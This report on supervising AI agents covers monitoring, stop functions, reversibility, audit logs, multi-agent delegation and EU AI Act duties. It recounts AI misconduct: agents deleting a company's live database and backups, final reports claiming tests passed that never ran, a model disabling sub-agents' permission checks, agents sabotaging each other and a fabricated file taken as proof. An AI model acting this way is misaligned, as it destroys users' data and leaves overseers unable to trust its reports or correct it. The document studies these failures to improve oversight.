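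## Watching, stopping and reconstructing an agent's work

Permissions and automatic reviewers let most of an agent's actions through, including some that are wrong in ways no rule describes. Someone then has to notice the mistake, while the agent is working or afterwards, and repair it if possible. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) examines what this work requires. Passi and Singh wrote it for the research institute Data & Society and drew on fieldwork in a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks.

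### From goal to plan to execution

An agent may misread the user's goal, or it may make a sound plan and then not follow it. Passi and Singh use the term *goal-plan-execution gap* for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did. They expect better agents to fail less often, but still to fail sometimes. A very reliable agent can be harder to supervise, because people watch it less closely when it nearly always succeeds.

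They name four conditions for effective oversight:

- *Knowledge* means that the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- *Observation* means that she can see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its result.
- *Control* means that she can limit its tools and data, require confirmation and rule out some courses of action.
- *Intervention* means that she can pause, redirect or reverse its work in time.

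Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. The hotel agent's user may have a stop button, but she has no reason to press it unless she knows that calendar entries go out of date and can see which week the agent is searching. In the products Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly supplied intervention and some control. They neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

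Supervisors can apply these conditions before a task by *steering* (setting limits and giving instructions), during it by *monitoring*, and after it by *auditing*. When steering, a user who explains little leaves the agent to guess at the method, but one who explains everything does much of the work herself. In one small trial at the laboratory, an agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made the run more expensive.

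### A right answer by the wrong method

In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to compare the forward speed of fruit flies with a small light on and with it off, using speeds that tracking software had estimated from each frame of video. The laboratory calculates both averages for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the team's margin of error, so a check of the output alone would have passed it.

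The team then reviewed how the agent had reached those figures. Instead of doing the calculation for each fly, the agent had used a single fly, which had an unusually large amount of labelled data, to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, called Ryo in the study, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With other flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer in a file that looked just as tidy.

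A simple plot can help people monitor an agent's work. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo checked the analysis by plotting the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the curves do not alternate, something has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but it misses some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame and still produce a plausible plot.

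Passi and Singh conclude that builders should show the few cues that reveal a serious failure instead of everything the agent does, which is usually too much to read. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east.

The fieldwork consists of cases from one laboratory, whose staff were looking for faults because their job was to test agents. It shows that an agent can follow a wrong procedure and still pass a check on its output, but not how often this happens. Ordinary users would probably find fewer such errors, since most would stop checking once they saw a tidy output file.

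### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how people supervise agents in daily use. It covers Claude Code up to early 2026, before automatic review became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.)

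Anthropic's interpretation is that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Users' reasons for interrupting give this some support. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is hard to do without following the work. Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with an expert user ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with a novice. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code.

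The same figures also fit the view that people review less. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns. According to the follow-up study, each user message sets off about 10 actions on average, so that amounts to roughly one interruption per 110 actions. Interruptions are also a poor measure of attention, because someone who watches closely and sees nothing wrong does not interrupt, and neither does someone who isn't watching.

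Part of the increase may reflect a change in how people object. A user who approves every action can refuse at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. Measuring whether experienced users correct the agent more often overall would require counting refusals as well as interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day.

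Other research casts doubt on whether close monitoring is typical. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on, and interviews in which 17 developers described relying on spot checks. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where more can go wrong.

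Both interpretations are probably right about some users. The data show that experienced users step in more often per turn, but not that they catch more of what goes wrong, because nobody counted the failures they missed. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps when the model detects its own uncertainty, but the agent with the fruit flies took its shortcut without asking.

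### Stopping an agent

A stop function is the most familiar form of intervention, and EU law requires one for some systems, but not every agent has one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four others that run by themselves: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all of its agents at once, which could make an employee hesitate to act when one agent merely looks suspicious.

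Even a good stop button only helps if someone notices the problem in time. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost more than 4,600 files. If an agent runs overnight, there may be nobody watching it.

Stopping an agent partway also leaves its task unfinished. If the user halts the hotel agent just after it pays, the room stays booked but the conference organiser never hears about it. The user needs to know which steps the agent has completed before deciding whether to finish the job or reverse it.

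### Undoing what it did

Whether an overseer can reverse an agent's step depends on the kind of action. After a *reversible* action, someone can restore the earlier state. A *compensable* action cannot be undone, but a further action can make up for some or all of the harm. An *irreversible* action can be neither undone nor compensated for.

| Kind of action | Hotel agent | Programming agent |
|---|---|---|
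| Reversible | Books a room with free cancellation | Edits a file that has a saved earlier version |
| Compensable | Books a room with a cancellation fee | Releases a faulty update, which a corrected one can replace |
| Irreversible | Emails private details to a stranger | Deletes the only copy of a database |

An action can also move from one row to another over time, as when free cancellation expires or somebody deletes the last backup. A rollback returns a system to a saved state, which must therefore be recent, intact and out of the agent's reach. Rolling back also removes any good work done since the save, and it affects only the system that was saved, so restoring a project folder does not recall an email.

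Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do. Anthropic classified 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample of other companies' agents as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 355,942 tool calls by programming agents and found that 0.3% matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is still about one match for every five sessions, although the matches may cluster in a few sessions and many are probably harmless. With so few of these actions, it would be practical for a builder to put a stronger safeguard on them, if the harness could identify them reliably.

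### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A single request from the agent to Railway, the company's cloud provider, erased the database and its backups within nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

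Nobody could realistically have pressed a stop button in that time, so the outcome depended on safeguards already in place. Several were missing, according to a copy of Crane's post on Readwise. The agent used an access token that the company had created for routine work on web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation. It also kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so one deletion removed both. The newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

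PocketOS restored that old copy and began rebuilding its customers' reservations by hand from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, according to the AI Incident Database. In the terms above, the company was compensating for a loss it could not reverse, and it expected the work to take weeks. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The deletion was reversible only because the provider could recover the data, though Crane had at first understood that it could recover nothing.

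A delay protects an unattended agent's user better than a simple confirmation step. An agent that can request a deletion can often confirm it too, but a two-day delay gives people time to notice that something is missing. Crane asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. These would also help if the people who receive them read them.

Most of the published detail comes from Crane, who blamed both of his suppliers and had an interest in how the story was told. Similar incidents have happened elsewhere, though. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude Code erased the live system of Alexey Grigorev's course website after a setup mistake on his new laptop. Amazon's cloud support staff helped him recover his data, and he wrote that he had relied too much on the agent. Other owners may not get their data back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s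 entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season.

### Records that do not rest on the agent's account

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, which he called a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards. Passi and Singh warn that these explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The request that reached Railway is much better evidence of what happened.

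An agent's ordinary final report has the same weakness. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared programming agents' reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report made only four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. This share was only about 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a poor indicator that something went wrong.

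Some claims had no support in the agents' logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed that it had only searched through the test files and never run the tests. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the server, but its log contained no command to do so. The researchers also used a language model to judge whether the logs supported the claims, and checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of these claims and the human checker accepted 36%. The sample was not representative, so these figures don't show how often agents make false claims in general, but the gap is a reason to test a model before relying on it for this check.

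Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan when the agent had departed from it. To measure this, the researchers reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

where C(R, X) is the share of the report's steps that also appear in X in the same order. A positive value means that the report matches the plan better than it matches the log. The median was zero across 2,327 sessions, but the value rose as the work diverged from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse, because most reports contain so few claims. Part of the correlation may also be built in, since the log enters the calculation of both divergence and Rep. It is still a reason to consult the log when a plan has changed, which is when a report is most likely to mislead.

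The harness can write a better record automatically, because every tool call passes through it. Kolt makes a similar point in *Governing AI Agents* (2025): unlike human agents, AI agents can leave detailed records of all their activities by design. For the hotel booking, a useful record would contain:

- the user's request and any restrictions, in her own words
- each tool call with its exact arguments, time and result
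- the source of each important detail, such as the calendar entry that supplied the dates
- the credential the agent used, and what the user saw and answered at each approval prompt
- the versions of the model, harness and settings
- the state of the booking and the card afterwards, as the hotel and the bank report it

The last item matters because a record of what the agent attempted does not prove that the action worked. In a Microsoft study described below, the agent's running account listed three items added to a food order, but the browser had added only two. The participant believed the account. The record should also be stored where the agent cannot edit or delete it, unlike PocketOS's backups. Detailed records also have a drawback, since they store the user's private messages and data in one more place.

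### Making a trace easier to check

A complete record helps only if someone can find any errors in it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of this problem with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

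The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart encourages that reasoning. The agent with the fruit flies shows that a supervisor does need to check the process, but by looking at what each step did.

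For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the old display. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old display. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence only just exceeds what chance would explain.

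The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met got a green tick. They suggest that these ticks may have raised people's confidence. A builder could avoid some of these errors by ticking a requirement only when the harness has evidence from outside the model, such as a completed test run or the hotel's confirmation.

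### Tracing an agent from outside

The hotel and the conference organiser cannot see the user's trace. If something goes wrong, they first need to know that they dealt with an agent and who is responsible for it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed agent identifiers for this purpose in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier indicates whether an agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. It resembles a watermark on a generated image but also covers actions the agent takes through tools, such as making a booking. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) adds that an identifier should indicate which developer is accountable, and urges governments to support common standards.

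Few products provided this by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published a stable name and a range of network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

A name alone is easy to copy. Only ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature to each web request, which a website can check against a key that OpenAI publishes. The signature would prove to the hotel that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who had asked for the room or why. Finding that out requires somebody to match the request to a trace, and the company that holds the trace has to cooperate. Even a developer may not be able to do the matching. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link the separate requests that customers' agents send to its models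 into one session.

Deployers also have little information when they choose a product. Ten of the 30 agents showed detailed traces of their actions, six showed only summarised reasoning, and for many business products Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Of 240 entries on safety, such as test results and known incidents, 135 had no public information. A feature may exist without being documented, and some of these products have changed since. But when the researchers asked the companies for corrections, they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, so customers may have to ask about a feature before signing. Passi and Singh advise deployers to require access to incident logs and the right to an independent review in the contract.

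## Agents that hand work to other agents

Reconstructing how a task was done is harder when several agents worked on it. An *orchestrator* agent divides a task among other agents, called *sub-agents*. Each sub-agent has its own context, which holds what the orchestrator passes on and whatever the sub-agent looks up itself. Builders divide work this way to run several parts at once and to keep any one context from filling up. A supervisor then has to work out whether an action came from the user's request or only from another agent's decision.

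### One booking, three agents

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a room for the Lisbon conference, under 150 euros a night. I need to be able to cancel, because the dates may move." An orchestrator reads her calendar, has one sub-agent search for hotels, and then tells another to make the booking.

| | What the user wrote | What the booking sub-agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Under 150 euros a night | Up to 450 euros in total |
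| Cancellation | She needs to cancel if the dates move | Choose a rate that allows cancellation |
| Hotel and dates | "For the Lisbon conference" | Hotel Aurora, three nights from 12 May |

The sub-agent books a rate that allows cancellation until midnight. This satisfies the instruction but is useless to someone whose dates may change next week, and the sub-agent was not given the reason for the restriction. The price limit has changed too. If the hotel had only two nights left, the sub-agent could pay 225 euros for each. The sub-agent is also not told that the orchestrator chose the hotel and the dates, so it has no reason to question them.

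Anthropic traces this confusion to the orchestrator's instruction taking the place of the user's message inside a sub-agent. Everything in the instruction therefore looks authorised, both to the sub-agent and to any automatic reviewer that judges the sub-agent's actions against it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar invented example. A contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text request that leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The report recommends structured handoffs, in which the chatbot fills in a form and an empty field makes the booking agent stop and ask. This would have prevented the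 Sydney mistake but not the Lisbon one, because the entry "cancellable: yes" would have been true. A form passes on only the details its designer expected to matter, unless it also has a field for the user's own words.

Reid and colleagues report that Cemri and colleagues (2025) attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. Some agents withheld information, drifted from the task, or guessed when they should have asked. Reid and colleagues also describe a test by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A supervisor who has time to check only one thing should therefore probably check the orchestrator's plan.

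### Permissions that should narrow

The Lisbon orchestrator can read the calendar, use the web, send email and spend up to 450 euros. The search sub-agent needs only the web. If P is the set of permissions that the orchestrator holds and N is the set that a subtask needs, the sub-agent should receive no more than what is in both:

P_sub ⊆ P ∩ N

If a builder lets every sub-agent inherit the parent agent's permissions, the search sub-agent can use a payment card and an email account while it reads strangers' reviews, which cancels the security benefit of splitting the job.

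Spending limits need a further rule. Three sub-agents that each inherit a limit of 450 euros can spend 1,350 euros between them without any of them exceeding its own limit. If C is the orchestrator's limit and the sub-agents' limits are c₁ to cₙ, the harness has to ensure that

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ C

Narrow permissions can still fail if one agent can get another to use its permissions on the first agent's behalf. The search sub-agent has no card, but it could tell the booking sub-agent that the user has confirmed a different hotel. Security engineers call the booking sub-agent a *confused deputy* if it uses its own authority to carry out a request that nobody with authority made. Reid and colleagues consider language model agents especially prone to this, because developers generally do not train models to question whether an instruction is authorised. They recommend checking the user's current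 authorisation before each sensitive action instead of once at the start. In another of their examples, a manager cuts a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only on the first day, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

A user who stops the orchestrator also has to stop its sub-agents, which may otherwise keep running with their permissions intact. Reid and colleagues advise builders to pass the stop signal down the chain and to give each sub-agent a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

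The harness has to enforce all of this because an orchestrator can get it wrong. In very rare cases, Mythos 5.1 switched off its sub-agents' permission checks. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing down in advance which agents an application may contain, what each may do and how the group may change. Separate software then enforces those limits on every message and tool call. Their prototype of the main mechanisms shows that the design can run, but not how many bad handoffs it would stop.

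### Checks when work goes out and comes back

Claude Code's auto mode runs its reviewer both when the orchestrator delegates a task and when the sub-agent finishes it. At delegation, the reviewer compares the task with the user's messages and can refuse it. Anthropic puts a check here because the task is no longer recognisable as the orchestrator's idea after the handoff. The sub-agent's own actions then go through the usual review. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer reads its whole history of actions, in case something the sub-agent read hijacked it. If the history looks suspicious, the harness adds a warning to the results but still delivers them.

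The check on return comes too late to prevent a payment, and its warning goes to the orchestrator, which is another model, not to the user. The check can still keep a bad result from spreading to the rest of the task. Anthropic's published error rates for the reviewer do not separate handoffs from other actions, so it is unclear how often either check works.

The check on the way out would probably have passed the Lisbon booking, since the user did ask for a room. Somebody has to compare the chosen rate with her original sentence to catch the midnight deadline. The simplest remedy is to attach her words to every handoff and label whatever the orchestrator added. This conflicts with another good recommendation from Reid and colleagues, to give each agent as little private information as possible. A request may mention an illness or a salary that a sub-agent reading the open web should not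 have. The builder could give such a sub-agent only the relevant restriction and its reason, and give the full request to the reviewer.

### When safety is nobody's task

A team can also fail when every handoff is accurate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The test therefore measured which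 goal the agents sacrificed.

In each team, a manager split the program into eight modules, and eight coders wrote one module each. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor its team's performance on one task predicted how the team would do on another.

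Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Coders kept to their own modules and ran the whole program on real data less often, so they were less likely to find that it was missing patients. Those that did find out were less likely to fix it. The researchers had a model label these behaviours in the transcripts, then estimated how far these behaviours explained each arrangement's advantage over the plain team.

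| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team | Advantage left after allowing for testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

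The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, set out what the finished system had to achieve. It hardly affected how often agents tested the program, and apparently worked by making each coder more cautious. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone had uneven effects with two of the models. The advantage of group chat was not statistically significant, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

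The explanation is strongest for the sepsis task. On the recommender task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. A team that missed more patients also spent less money, so the size of the gap depends on assuming that the single agent struck the right balance between the two. That assumption seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal. The study also covers only a few tasks and one company's models.

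Supervisors often want agents to stay within their assignments. Automatic reviewers exist partly to stop agents from going beyond their instructions, and a coding agent that rewrote every other agent's modules would also cause problems. The lead agent described by Srinivasan and colleagues avoids the conflict between staying within an assignment and looking at all of the work, because it has explicit permission to do the latter.

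The people in charge need a similar arrangement. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assign accountability to named roles in advance, because some harms come from many individually reasonable steps and investigators may never find a single culprit. For a chain of agents, the obvious choice is whoever operates the orchestrator, since that party sees the original request, decides what to pass on and can stop the rest of the chain. If each team answers only for its own sub-agent, the teams have divided responsibility as the eight coders did.

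### One agent for each user

Srinivasan's agents shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead studied agents that serve different people who need the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. In the main comparison, the team's agents could message one another. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

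| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic, facts spread over several calls | Patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

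In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order or booking, and one person made a specific request, such as to pay more than her share so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams of agents did.

The reasons differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing as the group grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. With the shared bookings, the paying agent often paid before reading its messages. The request had been sent to it in at least 94% of completed bookings, but was in its context when it paid in only 47% to 67%.

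The remedies that worked differed by task. A lead agent helped with the computing budget, and teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when the lead was told to rank jobs by value. For the shared bookings, letting only a lead complete them made almost no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded without any change and 47.4% with a lead. Blocking payment until the agent had read all its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when agents could not message one another and relied on shared patient notes. More communication is therefore not a safe default, and a builder has to find out where a particular group of agents fails.

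A single agent cannot always represent everyone, because it would have to hold every user's information in one context, and people with competing interests may not accept the same representative. The experiments measured the group's result, which can be good even when one member does badly.

### Agents with different owners

A company that runs all the agents in a team can read every trace, change any permission and appoint a lead. It loses these powers when its agent deals with somebody else's. For instance, if the hotel used its own agent to answer the booking sub-agent, each side might have a record of only its half of the exchange. A company can end up in this position without deciding to. Reid and colleagues point out that a customer who writes to its service agent may be using an agent too.

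Structured forms help less when work passes between organizations. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. Both logs contain the same correct-looking record. Once the supplier has shipped the goods, the buyer cannot reverse the order alone.

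Companies that deal with one another regularly can agree on what terms mean, have both agents restate a deal before it becomes binding, and allow a waiting period in which people can cancel. They can also have each side sign its part of the log, so that any later change can be detected. Companies whose agents meet on the open web have no such agreement.

Agents that share a system may still fail to recognise a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of the same model to convert one program, each into a different programming language, without telling any copy about the others. The agents soon treated one another as deliberate obstacles and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6,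 the conflict ended by force or did not end. Someone who had seen all three instructions would have been able to remove the conflict with one sentence, but there may be no such person when the agents belong to different companies.

### When a second agent helps

Adding an agent can also improve oversight. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code caught far more dangerous commands than people did. In a further experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's. An ethics lead with authority over the team but no part in the ordinary chain of delegation brought them above the single agent's level. (Another Claude model did the scoring, and most of the newer models had smaller gaps to close.)

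In these cases, the extra agent had a different job from the agents it checked and could block or change their work. Simply asking more agents for their opinion is much less dependable. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with each agent holding only some of the facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

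Agents can create false evidence for one another. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude agent asked to look it up created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Checking where the file came from would have prevented the mistake, which happened even though the agents ran on models from different companies.

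Training may also make some agents poor checks on others. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training models to work as sub-agents helped cause a serious incident in which its agents deferred to one another. A builder who relies on a sub-agent to catch an orchestrator's mistakes should therefore test whether it refuses bad instructions from the orchestrator as well as from users.

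## How current rules divide duties among developers, builders and deployers

Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide in advance who answers for its agents, but the law also assigns duties. The European Union assigns most of them according to what a builder says its application is for. Financial regulators base them on the activity an agent carries out, while several US states base them on the size of the company that trained the model. The same agent can therefore face strict rules in one place and almost none in another.

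Suppose the agent that booked the hotel room in Lisbon is a general-purpose office agent. One company trained its model, and a second built the agent and sells it "for any office task". A logistics firm in Rotterdam gives the agent to its staff. One employee uses it to book her conference trip, and a few months later the personnel department uses it to rank job applicants.

### Models and systems in EU law

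The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The office agent fits this definition. Gardhouse and colleagues, who analyse how the Act applies to agents, cite the European Commission's view that an agent contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface.

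The model developer therefore has duties for the model, and the builder has duties for the agent. The Act calls both "providers". The logistics firm is the deployer. Someone who uses an agent only for private purposes is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model but never says what a model is. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. Most of the official definitions derive from work by the OECD, whose wording became more ambiguous over time. Sun and colleagues propose counting only the trained parameters and architecture as the model, so the office agent's instructions, tools, memory and permissions would all belong to the system.

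The boundary between model and system matters most when someone modifies one of them. Rewriting an agent's instructions changes only the system, but a builder who trains the model further may also become a model provider, with a second set of duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set the threshold for this at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which few builders will reach. Nearly everything a builder does to turn a model into an agent therefore leaves the model's legal status unchanged.

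In a criminal case that depended on the same boundary, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the application's developers, not the underlying model, because it found that components of the application had elicited the behaviour. A court could reason similarly about an agent whose builder had told it never to pause before a payment. But AlienChat concerned text and obscenity law, so the case is only a loose guide to how courts will treat an agent's actions.

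Other disputes show why the boundary can be hard to apply. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, partly over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that changes to the service may not remove personal data already embedded in the model. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, used the boundary in its defence, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces. Clearview kept most of its American market but lost access to Australia, Canada and the EU, though Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences in privacy law.

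### When the agent counts as high-risk

Most of the Act's requirements for systems apply only to those classed as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and some credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

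Classification depends on what the agent is for, not how autonomous it is. Ranking job applicants is therefore a high-risk use, while booking a hotel is not, no matter how much the agent can spend without asking. A builder also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding an approval prompt. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification because it does not change what the system is for.

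A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A builder could therefore sell a general-purpose agent for every use and disclaim the regulated ones in the small print. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would largely prevent this. If the materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat its intended purpose as including them, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the presentation promotes the excluded use.

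| How the builder presents the office agent | Likely status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| "For any office task", with no exclusions | High-risk |
| "For any office task", with recruitment excluded in the terms of service but shown in a sales video | High-risk |
| For travel and expenses only, with recruitment excluded in every document | Not high-risk, unless somebody changes its purpose |

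The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026 and opened for comments until 23 July. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a builder who departs from it will need to document why.

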